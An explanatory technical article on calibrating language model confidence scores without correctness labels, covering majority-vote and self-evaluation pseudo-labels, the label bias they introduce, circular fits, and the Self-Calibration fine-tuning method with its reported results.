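# Majority votes and self-evaluation as pseudo-labels for calibrating language model confidence

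## Calibrators, correctness labels and pseudo-labels

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. Its answers to questions in trivia, mathematics or medicine read about as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right. People who build on such a model therefore often want a confidence score for each answer, a number between 0 and 1 that helps them decide whether to accept the answer, check it or ask again. The score works as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that a fraction p of the answers given confidence p are correct. For example, about 80 of 100 answers with confidence 0.8 should be right.

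Raw confidence scores seldom have this property. The usual remedy is a calibrator, a function fitted afterward that turns a raw score into a probability that the answer is correct. Fitting one requires someone to mark a set of the model's answers as right (1) or wrong (0), and these marks are called correctness labels. When no one can supply them, researchers have used pseudo-labels from the model itself, based on either the answer that most of its samples agree on or its own evaluation of its answer.

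### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Five of its answers have confidence 0.9, and four of those are right. The other five have confidence 0.7, and two are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made it their main measure:

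ECE = Σ (|B| / N) × |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|

Here B runs over the bins and N is the number of answers. The ten answers fall into two bins with gaps of 0.1 and 0.3, so the ECE is 0.20. The ECE depends on the choice of bins, so comparisons between papers that bin differently are rough at best.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence and its outcome of 0 or 1, which is 0.25 in the example. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 of them and ties in 10, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71.

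| Confidence given to the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw: 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Calibrated: 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Constant: 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The last row assigns every answer the same confidence, the model's overall accuracy of 0.6. All ten answers land in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE is zero. But the score cannot rank the answers, since every pair is a tie. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this case as its reason for reporting AUROC next to ECE. The Brier score is more reliable because it penalizes both miscalibration and failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. The raw score's 0.25 is the sum of 0.05 for the first and 0.20 for the second, while the constant's 0.24 comes entirely from the second. The constant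 still has the lower Brier score, so a low value alone does not show that a confidence is informative.

### What raw scores look like

Four raw scores are common in this literature. The token probability is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, usually corrected for length. Verbalized confidence is the number a model writes when asked how sure it is. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True" or "Yes" when asked whether its own answer is correct. The vote share is the fraction of sampled answers that match a given answer.

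In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured all four on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, after training it further on mathematics. The model averaged about 64% accuracy on five mathematics test sets (60% when it also had to state a confidence) and 31% on five sets of factual questions.

| Raw score | Mathematics: mean confidence | ECE | AUROC | Factual questions: mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
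|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| P(True) | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Vote share | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.74 |

All four scores are too high on both kinds of question, and far too high on factual ones. The vote share does best, but on factual questions its average is still twice the accuracy. These figures come from one small model, but it is common for scores to rank answers fairly well and still be poorly calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found this in open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families. A calibrator can help in such cases.

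One reason for the mismatch is that token probability concerns a particular wording, and a right answer can appear in many wordings ("Washington", "George Washington, the first US president") that split the probability between them. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that Anthropic's largest models at the time were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions once lettered options removed this ambiguity. Another reason is later training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, report that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human ratings hurt calibration even when they raise accuracy. They also report that tuned models are more confident in an answer that appears as their own output than in the same answer from a user, which is directly relevant to P(True).

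The errors also don't always run in the same direction. When Kadavath and colleagues asked their pretrained models for P(True) without worked examples in the prompt, typical values were near 0.5, whereas Qwen3-8B's are near 1 on mathematics. No single correction works for both, so each model needs its own. Developers rarely provide one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

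### Fitting a calibrator with correctness labels

The three standard calibrators each start from pairs of a raw score and a correctness label y on questions held out from training. For convenience, the first two convert the raw confidence p to its logit, z = log(p / (1 − p)), and convert back with the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

- **Temperature scaling** divides the logit by one number T, giving q = σ(z / T). A T above 1 pulls confidences towards the middle. With several answer options, the same T divides all their logits before they become probabilities.
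- **Platt scaling** fits two numbers, q = σ(az + b), so it can shift scores as well as stretch them. For this method and for temperature scaling one picks the values that make the observed labels most likely.
- **Isotonic regression** assumes no formula. It looks for the non-decreasing step function f that minimises Σ (f(p) − y)². In practice one sorts the answers by score and, wherever a higher score comes with a lower fraction correct, merges the neighbours and gives them their common average.

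On the ten answers above, isotonic regression returns the fraction correct in each group, 0.8 and 0.4. Platt scaling reaches the same values with a ≈ 1.33 and b ≈ −1.53. Temperature scaling cannot reach 0.4, because it keeps a confidence of 0.7 above 0.5 for every T. It still works well when a model is uniformly overconfident. Guo and colleagues found that a single temperature cut one image classifier's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. Kadavath and colleagues found that one temperature, T = 2.5, largely corrected the calibration of a model tuned on human ratings across three separate evaluations.

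None of these methods does much to improve ranking. Temperature and Platt scaling (with a positive a) preserve the order of the scores, and isotonic regression can only change it by adding ties. If a raw score does not separate right answers from wrong ones, the calibrated score will be close to the constant in the last row of the first table.

### When the labels are missing

A calibrator with one or two parameters needs few labels, but they should come from questions like those it will be used on. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out questions and the later ones are drawn from the same distribution, and labels from school mathematics are a poor substitute for labels from cardiology. An experiment by Kadavath and colleagues illustrates the effect of a mismatch. They trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. With labels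 from trivia questions only, its Brier score on a story-completion task was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. Adding labels from that task and others lowered the score to 0.108.

Correctness labels for the questions of interest may be hard or impossible to get. Marking an answer about a rare disease or tax law takes a specialist's time, and questions about last week's events or unsolved problems have no answer key yet. Free-text answers are hard to label even when the facts are known, because many different replies can be acceptable and somebody has to judge each one. Short answers, multiple choice and code with unit tests avoid this last problem, which is one reason most calibration research uses them.

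### Collecting votes and self-evaluations

An example from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) shows how a vote works. A man on a 60-mile bike trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. How far does he travel between the stops? Google's PaLM-540B answered 40 when it took the most likely token at every step, but two randomly sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25. Collecting pseudo-labels from such samples takes three steps.

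1. Put the question to the model k times, with enough randomness that the solutions differ. Suppose k = 10.
2. Extract the final answer from each solution and group equivalent answers. Suppose seven solutions give 25, two give 40 and one gives 20.
3. Label each answer by its group. Marked by agreement with the majority vote, the seven 25s get 1 and the rest get 0. Marked by vote share, the answers get 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

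The second step is easy for numbers but hard for prose. For mathematics, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, match the final answers exactly. For factual questions, they count two answers as equal only if a second, smaller model finds that each implies the other. Free text therefore makes both votes and correctness labels harder to collect. The vote share also depends on whether an answer counts as a vote for itself. If it does, the lone 20 has a share of 1/10. Zollo and colleagues compare an answer only with the other samples, which would give it 0. The difference is small with many samples, but with two that disagree, the label is 0.5 if self-votes count and 0 if they don't.

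Self-evaluation needs only one answer. The model is shown the question with its proposed answer and asked whether the answer is true or false, and the result is either its verdict or the probability it assigns to "True". *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (2025) uses the prompt "Is the answer correct? (Yes/No)" and estimates that this adds roughly as much computation as generating ten tokens, whereas a majority vote requires generating k full answers. Kadavath and colleagues got better calibration when they put solved examples before the question, and better judgments on short-answer tasks when they showed the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them. They also found that models of every size judged the samples of smaller models more easily than those of larger ones, perhaps because a model's own samples tend to be close to what it already considers correct.

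Both procedures can yield hard labels, which are 0 or 1, or soft labels in between. For example, the verdict "True" is a hard label and P(True) is a soft one. For answers with the same raw score, the usual fitting losses are smallest at the same confidence with either kind of label, as long as the labels have the same average. Four answers labeled 1, 1, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.75, as do four answers with soft labels of 0.75. Kadavath and colleagues relied on this when they built their training data. They drew 30 answers to each question and, if 20 were right, included 20 copies of the question marked "known" and 10 marked "unknown".

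In the bike example, rounding the ten vote shares to hard majority labels raises their average from 0.54 to 0.70, so the two kinds of label pull a calibrator towards different values. Keeping only the winning answer to each question makes every hard label 1, which leaves the calibrator no variation to fit.

### From confidence score to training target

Majority voting started as a way to get better answers. Wang and colleagues in 2022 sampled 40 solutions per question and took the most common answer, which raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also noticed that the share of samples that agreed with the most common answer tracked accuracy closely, and suggested using it as an estimate of uncertainty. Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) the same year.

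By November 2023, Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues were using the vote share over ten samples as a confidence score in *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know*, partly because the closed models they studied did not provide token probabilities. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) then compared vote share with P(True) in *Self-Consistency Boosts Calibration for Math Reasoning*, with 16 samples per question. For the instruction-tuned version of Mixtral-8x7B on GSM8K, the vote share had a Brier score of 0.086, against 0.198 for P(True). On the smaller Mistral-7B, P(True) had the lower ECE (0.127 against 0.148) but again the worse Brier score. The paper attributes P(True)'s occasional good ECE to most answers falling into a few bins.

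In all of this work the vote share or P(True) is itself the confidence. For the vote share that means paying for the samples again with every new question: in the tests by Ni and colleagues, ten answers took 3.2 seconds per question and one answer 0.37. The alternative is to collect votes or self-evaluations once, on a set of unlabelled questions, and use them as targets for fitting something else. The raw score u can then be something cheap, such as the token probability of a single answer, and the calibrator g is the function that minimises

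Σ (g(u) − ỹ)²

where the pseudo-label ỹ stands in the place of the correctness label y. Afterwards each new question needs one answer and one evaluation of g. The input has to differ from the target, since a vote share fitted to itself returns itself. The arithmetic is the same as with an answer key, but g now estimates how often answers with score u win the vote or pass the model's own check, and this can differ from how often they are correct, because pseudo-labels may be wrong in ways that matter.

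## What a calibrator learns from a pseudo-label: a worked example

The gap between a calibrator's output and the probability of being correct depends on the errors in the pseudo-labels it was fitted to. A short derivation gives the exact relation.

### The label bias

Write A for an answer's pseudo-label (ỹ above) and Z for its correctness (y above), each 0 or 1. Suppose the calibrator can take any value at each raw score u and has plenty of unlabelled questions to learn from. Its value at u then approaches the average pseudo-label there, P(A = 1 | u), while the user of the confidence wants P(Z = 1 | u). Each of these splits into two parts:

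P(A = 1 | u) = P(A = 1, Z = 1 | u) + P(A = 1, Z = 0 | u)

P(Z = 1 | u) = P(A = 1, Z = 1 | u) + P(A = 0, Z = 1 | u)

Answers that are correct and also marked correct appear in both lines, so they drop out when we subtract:

P(A = 1 | u) − P(Z = 1 | u) = P(A = 1, Z = 0 | u) − P(A = 0, Z = 1 | u)

The right-hand side is the rate of false-positive labels minus the rate of false-negative labels at that score. With enough questions, this label bias is the calibrator's entire error against the truth. The derivation applies to any source of labels, including majority votes, agreement with a single other sample, and the model's own verdict. For soft labels, the error is the average of A − Z at score u. Temperature and Platt scaling cannot take an arbitrary value at every score, so they approximate P(A = 1 | u) with a curve of a fixed parametric form and may add fitting error to the bias.

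The identity involves only two rates at each score, so we don't need to know which labels are wrong. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) likewise observes, for image classifiers with corrupted labels, that calibration requires the average label noise in each bin, which is much easier to estimate than whether each label is correct.

### One thousand answers

Suppose a model has answered 1,000 questions and its raw score is high for 600 answers and low for the other 400, with no values in between. Each answer gets the label 1 if it agrees with the majority vote of other samples. The counts below are invented, and whoever fits the calibrator would not see the correctness column.

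| | High score (600) | Low score (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the vote, correct | 480 | 140 |
| Agrees, wrong (false-positive label) | 90 | 80 |
| Disagrees, correct (false-negative label) | 6 | 60 |
| Disagrees, wrong | 24 | 120 |
| Fraction agreeing, which the calibrator reports | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Fraction correct | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Label bias | 0.15 − 0.01 = 0.14 | 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05 |
| Labels that are wrong | 16% | 35% |

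The calibrator's ECE is 0 when measured against the agreement labels, but 0.6 × 0.14 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.104 when measured against the true labels. Someone who accepts all 600 high-score answers because their reported confidence is 0.95 would expect 30 errors but get 114.

The low-score labels are wrong more than twice as often as the high-score ones, but their bias is about a third as large because the 80 false positives and 60 false negatives mostly cancel. In the high-score group, almost all the errors are in the same direction. A low rate of wrong labels still limits the bias, which can never exceed that rate. *ALIVE* (2026), which studies learning from several sources of data, proves a version of this bound, showing that a source's rate of disagreement with the majority differs from its true error rate by at most the rate at which the majority is wrong. The bias in the high-score group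 is 0.14, close to its bound of 0.16, while the bias in the low-score group is far below its bound of 0.35.

### Which way the bias points

If labels err at random, the calibrator becomes too cautious about good answers. Let f be the fraction of wrong answers that get the label 1, m the fraction of right answers that get the label 0, and p the true accuracy at some score. If f and m are the same at every score, the fitted value is

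P(A = 1 | u) = f + (1 − f − m) p

With f = m = 0.2, an accuracy of 0.9 becomes a reported 0.74, and an accuracy of 0.1 becomes 0.26. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) proves a corresponding result for classifiers with any number of classes. When uniform noise like this corrupts the labels, the probabilities that fit them are closer to equal across classes and are not calibrated to the true labels.

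Fitting a calibrator to noisy labels can leave a model worse calibrated than before. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, trained classifiers on four tabular datasets, including income and credit default data, and simulated two to four annotators who flipped the held-out labels at fixed rates. They fitted temperature scaling, Platt scaling and a binned calibrator to the average of these annotations. The ECE against the original labels rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and calibrator. On the income data, Platt scaling raised it from 6.6% to 12.3%.

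The 1,000 answers show the opposite pattern, with overconfidence at the top, because f changes with the score. In the high-score group, 90 of the 114 wrong answers agree with the vote (79%), compared with 80 of 200 in the low-score group (40%). One would expect this from a language model, because a strong preference for a wrong answer raises both that answer's raw score and its number of votes. Such cases are not rare on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that, for two models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, about half of the majority answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong.

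Some methods for noisy labels would make calibration worse here. *LWCal* (2026), designed for classifiers on tabular data, gives less weight to calibration points whose label contradicts the model's score. In the high-score group, these are the 30 answers that disagree with the vote, and 24 of their labels are right. The rule would give less weight to these 30 labels, keep the 90 false positives at full weight and push the reported 0.95 even higher. The rule is sensible when label errors have nothing to do with the model, but that assumption fails for pseudo-labels that come from the model itself.

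### Three circular fits

In the example, the raw score and the pseudo-label are different measurements, but if they are too closely related, the calibrator learns nothing about correctness.

If a system returns the majority answer and the same vote labels it, every label is 1, and any flexible calibrator reports a confidence of 1 for everything. PaLM-540B's majority answers on GSM8K were 74.4% correct, so this would have given an ECE of 0.256 against the truth and 0 against the labels. A milder version of the problem occurs when an answer's own vote counts toward its label. If other samples match the answer with probability s, its expected share of k votes, including its own, is s + (1 − s)/k. For s = 0.3, that is 0.37 with ten votes and 0.65 with two. The remedy is to sample the answer being scored separately from the votes that label it.

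Suppose the raw score is P(True) and the label is the model's own verdict, 1 whenever P(True) exceeds 0.5. *PseudoCal* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) described how temperature scaling fits T for image classifiers. Where prediction and label match, a smaller T lowers the loss by sharpening the confidences. Where they don't match, a larger T lowers the loss, and the best T balances the two groups. When the labels come from the same score, there are no mismatches, so the loss keeps falling as T shrinks towards zero and every confidence goes to 0 or 1.

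The ten answers from the previous section, five with confidence 0.9 and five with 0.7, show how quickly this happens. All ten get the label 1 because their confidence is above 0.5. The average log loss against these labels falls from 0.23 at T = 1 to 0.09 at T = 0.5. At T = 0.1, the confidence of 0.7 has become 0.9998, although only two of those five answers are right, and the ECE against the truth has doubled from 0.20 to 0.40. Platt scaling does the same by increasing its slope or shift without limit, and isotonic regression jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold.

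Hu and colleagues avoided this circularity by blending pairs of unlabelled images, 65% of one and 35% of the other, and labelling each blend with the model's prediction for the dominant image. The model's prediction for the blend sometimes differs from that label, so mismatches reappear. For one classifier on the Office-Home images, this cut the average ECE from 11.8% to 4.1%. The method works if the images whose predictions change easily under blending are also the ones the model gets wrong, which is a further assumption about the true labels.

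Training a model on its own top answers has a similar effect. In *Do not trust what you trust*, Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues (2024) studied image classifiers that label a lightly altered copy of an unlabelled picture and then learn to give the same label to a heavily altered copy. After some training, the predictions for the two copies matched on more than 80% of the unlabelled pictures used. For those pictures, the loss reduces to −log of the model's largest probability, which pushes the model towards certainty whether or not the answer is right. In one comparison, the largest logits for wrong classes rose from about 7.5 to nearly 12.5.

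When P(True), the model's own soft score, is both input and label, calibration leaves it unchanged. Platt scaling on the logit finds a = 1 and b = 0, and temperature scaling finds T = 1. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) notes that Platt scaling also finds a = 1 and b = 0 when a score is already calibrated. A developer who sees these values might therefore think the model needed no correction, but any score fitted to itself would produce them, however bad it was.

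Soft labels from another source avoid the loop, but they pass on their own bias, and training can increase it. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026), the training target was a vote share with an ECE of 0.093, and the trained model had an ECE of 0.432.

### Why agreement alone cannot identify the truth

Without further assumptions, no analysis of the unlabelled data can recover the bias and subtract it. The developer sees only that, of the 1,000 answers, 570 high-score answers agree with the vote and 30 disagree, while 220 low-score answers agree and 180 disagree. Very different patterns of correct and incorrect answers could produce these four counts.

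| What is true of the answers | Accuracy, high score | Accuracy, low score |
|---|---|---|
| All that agree are right, all that disagree are wrong | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| The invented counts above | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| All that agree are wrong, all that disagree are right | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The calibrator reports 0.95 and 0.55 in each case. Asking more questions would make the four numbers more precise, but they would still be the same in all three worlds.

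The theory of learning from noisy labels contains this argument in general form. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) shows that different true probabilities, paired with different error rates, can fit the same noisy data. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) likewise starts from the fact that the error rates cannot be identified without an additional assumption. A common assumption is that the data contain anchor points, which are examples whose true class is certain. For language models, an anchor point would be an answer known to be right or wrong, which is the same as a correctness label. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) examines only which evaluations are logically consistent with the observed agreements and disagreements. This rules out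 some evaluations but usually leaves many possible.

Several voters can do better if their errors are independent. Suppose each of K voters marks every answer right or wrong. The data give the frequencies of the 2^K possible vote patterns, and because these sum to one, only 2^K − 1 of them are free. The unknowns are two error rates for each voter and the overall fraction of correct answers, 2K + 1 in all. One voter gives one number for three unknowns, two voters give three numbers for five unknowns, and three voters give seven numbers for seven unknowns. Hanada and Futami show that three voters are enough, and that two are enough when the data also split into two score groups with different accuracies.

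Their result requires an assumption about which label means right, for instance that one particular voter marks right answers "right" more often than wrong ones. Without it, swapping right and wrong throughout fits the data equally well, as in the last row of the table. The voters' errors also have to be independent once we know whether the answer is correct. Repeated samples from one model fail this condition. They are independent given the question, but the model favours wrong answers on some questions, so one wrong sample makes it more likely that the others are wrong too.

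The third condition is that error rates don't vary with the score, and the 1,000 answers show how much depends on it. Over both groups together, f is 170/314 = 0.541 and m is 66/686 = 0.096. Suppose a developer somehow knew these figures exactly and inverted the formula from earlier:

p = (P(A = 1 | u) − f) / (1 − f − m)

The estimate would be 0.02 for the low-score group and 1.13 for the high-score group, which is too high to be a probability. With the second value clipped to 1, the ECE against the truth would be about 0.30, three times what it is with no correction for the bias. A usable correction needs the error rates at each score, and these have to come from outside the agreement data, either from a few checked answers or from a second model whose mistakes differ enough from those of the first.

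### Testing with pseudo-labels

A developer without correctness labels cannot detect the label bias by measuring ECE on held-out agreement labels, because those labels have the same bias as the ones used to fit the calibrator. The next table applies the fitted calibrator from the example to two possible sets of raw scores.

| Raw confidence, high and low | ECE against the vote, before and after | ECE against the truth, before and after |
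|---|---|---|
| 0.98 and 0.90 | 0.158 → 0 | 0.262 → 0.104 |
| 0.85 and 0.60 | 0.080 → 0 | 0.064 → 0.104 |

When tested against agreement labels, the calibrator appears to make the scores perfectly calibrated in both rows. It does help in the first row, because the raw score was so overconfident that even biased labels brought it closer to the truth. In the second row the raw score was reasonably good, and the calibrator made it worse. An experiment can therefore find large gains from inaccurate pseudo-labels if the raw scores were even less accurate.

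The Brier score is misleading in the same way. After fitting, it is 0.128 against the agreement labels and 0.205 against the true labels. A developer comparing two calibrators on agreement labels would choose whichever followed the vote more closely, including on the answers where the vote was wrong.

Hanada and Futami observed the reversal in the second row with human labels. They used CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs each labelled by three people, and reduced the task to telling animals from vehicles. Fitting a classifier's score to the average human label lowered its ECE against those labels but raised its ECE against the dataset's original ones. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) raises the same concern about evaluating classifiers, objecting to majority voting because it "always returns seemingly correct evaluations". An impossible result,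 such as an accuracy above 1, would at least show that a method's assumptions had failed, as the 1.13 above does.

### Sampling noise and label bias

The vote might have gone differently with other random samples, so part of the error in a pseudo-label is due to chance. More votes remove this part but not the rest.

Suppose a model answers two-choice questions. On the 80% that are easy, each sample is right with probability 0.9. On the other 20%, each sample is right with probability 0.4. A single sample is therefore right 80% of the time overall. The developer marks an answer correct if it matches the majority of k further samples. The table gives the accuracy of that majority, the accuracy it would have if every sample had an independent 80% chance of being right, and the label bias on each kind of question.

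| Votes (k) | Majority right, if errors were independent | Majority right, this model | Label bias, easy questions | Label bias, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 90% | 85% | −0.02 | 0.13 |
| 11 | 99% | 85% | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| 101 | 100% | 80% | 0.00 | 0.20 |

With independent errors, the majority vote converges on the correct answer. With this model, the majority's accuracy improves a little and then falls back to 80%, because adding votes on the hard questions makes the model's most common answer, which is wrong, more likely to win. That answer wins 60% of the time with one vote and 98% of the time with 101. More votes remove the bias on easy questions, where the errors came only from chance, but increase it on hard ones. After 101 votes, a calibrator whose raw score separated the two kinds of question would report 0.60 on the hard ones, where accuracy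 is 0.40.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, work out what a vote does establish. As the number of samples grows, the majority answer converges on the model's most probable answer. If the two leading answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, their stopping rule needs about

N ≈ 2(p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² × ln(1/ε)

samples before the chance of having picked the wrong leader falls to ε. For the easy questions and ε = 0.05 that is about nine samples, and for the hard ones about 150. At the end of those 150 samples the procedure certifies, correctly, that the model's favourite answer is the wrong one. The guarantee concerns the model's distribution of answers, and a check against the facts is a separate matter.

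With soft labels, the average vote share on the hard questions is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 whether it comes from one further sample or a hundred, as long as the answer being scored isn't counted as a vote. Extra votes only reduce the scatter around that average, and a calibrator that pools many questions averages out the scatter anyway. The bias stays at 0.52 − 0.40 = 0.12.

Zollo and colleagues put the two kinds of error into one inequality. Let c be the confidence a calibrator reports and S the vote share that an answer would have with unlimited samples. Then

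|P(Z = 1 | c) − c| ≤ |E[S | c] − c| + |E[Z − S | c]|

where E stands for the average over answers that receive confidence c. The first term on the right measures how well the calibrator has learned the vote share, and it shrinks as the number of unlabelled questions grows. The second is the gap between the vote share and correctness among those answers. No quantity of unlabelled questions or extra samples reduces it, and Zollo and colleagues state that assuming it to be small is an assumption about how good the vote share is as a stand-in. For majority labels Hanada and Futami prove something equally strict. If a vote of fixed size errs at rates that depend only on whether the answer is correct, its average label matches the true accuracy at every level only when the vote never errs in either direction.

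## Training a model to report its vote share: Self-Calibration, 2025

A calibrator with one or two parameters can only reshape a score the model already produces. Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, can change the score itself, including how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, Chengsong Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models so that P(True), which takes one answer to compute, would match a vote share computed from 32 answers. Their method, Self-Calibration, needs no answer key for training.

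The aim was to reduce computation. A majority vote uses as many samples on an easy question as on a hard one. With a reliable P(True), a system could stop sampling at the first answer whose score passes a threshold.

### The soft vote share

For each training question, Huang and colleagues sampled 32 solutions and computed P(True) for each. They then combined votes and self-evaluations in one number:

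soft vote share of answer y = (sum of P(True) over solutions ending in y) / (sum of P(True) over all solutions)

Take the ten solutions to the bike problem from the first section, with invented values of P(True).

| Final answer | P(True) of each solution | Sum | Plain vote share | Soft vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 5.6 | 0.70 | 5.6 / 7.0 = 0.80 |
| 40 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.0 / 7.0 = 0.14 |
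| 20 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.4 / 7.0 = 0.06 |

All seven solutions that end in 25 get the target 0.80, including the one whose P(True) was 0.6. Only the relative sizes of the P(True) values matter, since halving all of them halves both the numerator and the denominator. A model that is overconfident or underconfident by a constant factor therefore still gets usable targets.

The same division limits what self-evaluation can contribute. If all 32 solutions give the same answer, its soft vote share is 1 even when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.1 every time. A low P(True) can shift weight from one answer to another, but it can't lower the share of a unanimous wrong answer. Self-evaluation can also shift weight toward a wrong answer. With a P(True) of 0.9 for the two 40s and 0.4 for the other eight solutions, the share of 25 falls from 0.70 to 0.56 and the share of 40 rises to 0.36.

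Huang and colleagues say they raise the sampling temperature, which controls how random the solutions are, when the model is sure of the next token, to get more varied solutions. But their published formula lowers it in that case. The formula is 0.8 × 0.8^(1/H), where H is the model's uncertainty about the next token, so the temperature is 0.72 at H = 2 and 0.51 at H = 0.5. The test answers used a temperature of 1.0. Lower temperatures make samples more alike, so if the code follows the formula, the training targets are probably higher than the model's vote shares would be at test time.

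### The training

The questions came from nine public datasets of school mathematics, science, commonsense and logic, 2,000 from each. That makes 18,000 questions and 576,000 sampled solutions, a cost that later methods cut by collecting agreement from fewer samples. From these, Huang and colleagues selected 100,000 training examples, spread evenly over low, middle and high vote shares. The loss has two parts:

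Σ SmoothL1(P(True), soft vote share) + 0.1 × Σ −log p(solution | question)

The first sum runs over all the examples and pulls P(True) towards the target. The second sum runs only over solutions with a soft vote share above 0.75 and trains the model to write solutions like them. It is meant to keep the confidence training from damaging the model's reasoning.

Spreading the examples evenly across vote shares gives the model low targets to learn from, but it also shifts the values it learns. Suppose the model cannot tell apart a group of solutions in which 80% have a share of 1.0 and 20% have a share of 0.2. P(True) should approach their average, 0.84. If the selection keeps low-share solutions four times as often as high-share ones, the average in the training data drops to 0.6. This pushes confidence down, while popular wrong answers bias the labels upward, and the two effects may not cancel.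 Huang and colleagues did not test the method without the even spread.

The second part of the loss is a form of self-training, since the model learns from answers that its own votes favour. Jang, Jang and colleagues object in *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* that such methods look only at the final answer and may ignore the quality of the reasoning before it. These methods can still raise accuracy. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), models trained on their own consensus answers matched the accuracy of training with true answers on the same questions. After training, the models solved some problems that they had failed in all 32 earlier attempts.

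### The results

Huang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained on the output of the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They used new questions from GSM8K, SVAMP (more word problems) and ARC-Easy (school science), which were among the nine training sources. They also tested the models on MathQA, Object Counting and ARC-Challenge, which were not used in training, although ARC-Challenge contains the harder questions from the same collection as ARC-Easy. The table gives percentages before and after training.

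| Test set | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Qwen ECE | Qwen AUROC | DeepSeek ECE | DeepSeek AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 13.70 → 3.79 | 72 → 75 | 87.39 → 16.88 | 69 → 82 | 46.66 → 40.03 | 64 → 56 |
| SVAMP | 28.03 → 10.17 | 74 → 76 | 89.60 → 24.49 | 75 → 87 | 30.40 → 12.00 | 49 → 71 |
| ARC-Easy | 5.45 → 5.00 | 81 → 77 | 57.58 → 5.62 | 66 → 77 | 20.19 → 11.36 | 63 → 67 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.01 → 6.03 | 81 → 80 | 55.19 → 10.11 | 64 → 78 | 11.42 → 5.46 | 64 → 65 |
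| Object Counting | 27.85 → 9.69 | 54 → 59 | 72.41 → 5.82 | 68 → 81 | 47.26 → 4.60 | 50 → 68 |
| MathQA | 12.55 → 8.64 | 85 → 87 | 62.35 → 18.92 | 72 → 70 | 13.16 → 4.34 | 79 → 66 |

The ECE fell in all 18 cases. Its average over the six test sets fell from 15.8 to 7.2 for Llama, from 70.8 to 13.6 for Qwen and from 28.2 to 13.0 for DeepSeek. AUROC rose in 13 cases and fell in five. The weakest result is DeepSeek on GSM8K, where ECE barely improved and AUROC dropped from 64 to 56, close to the 50 expected from random scores.

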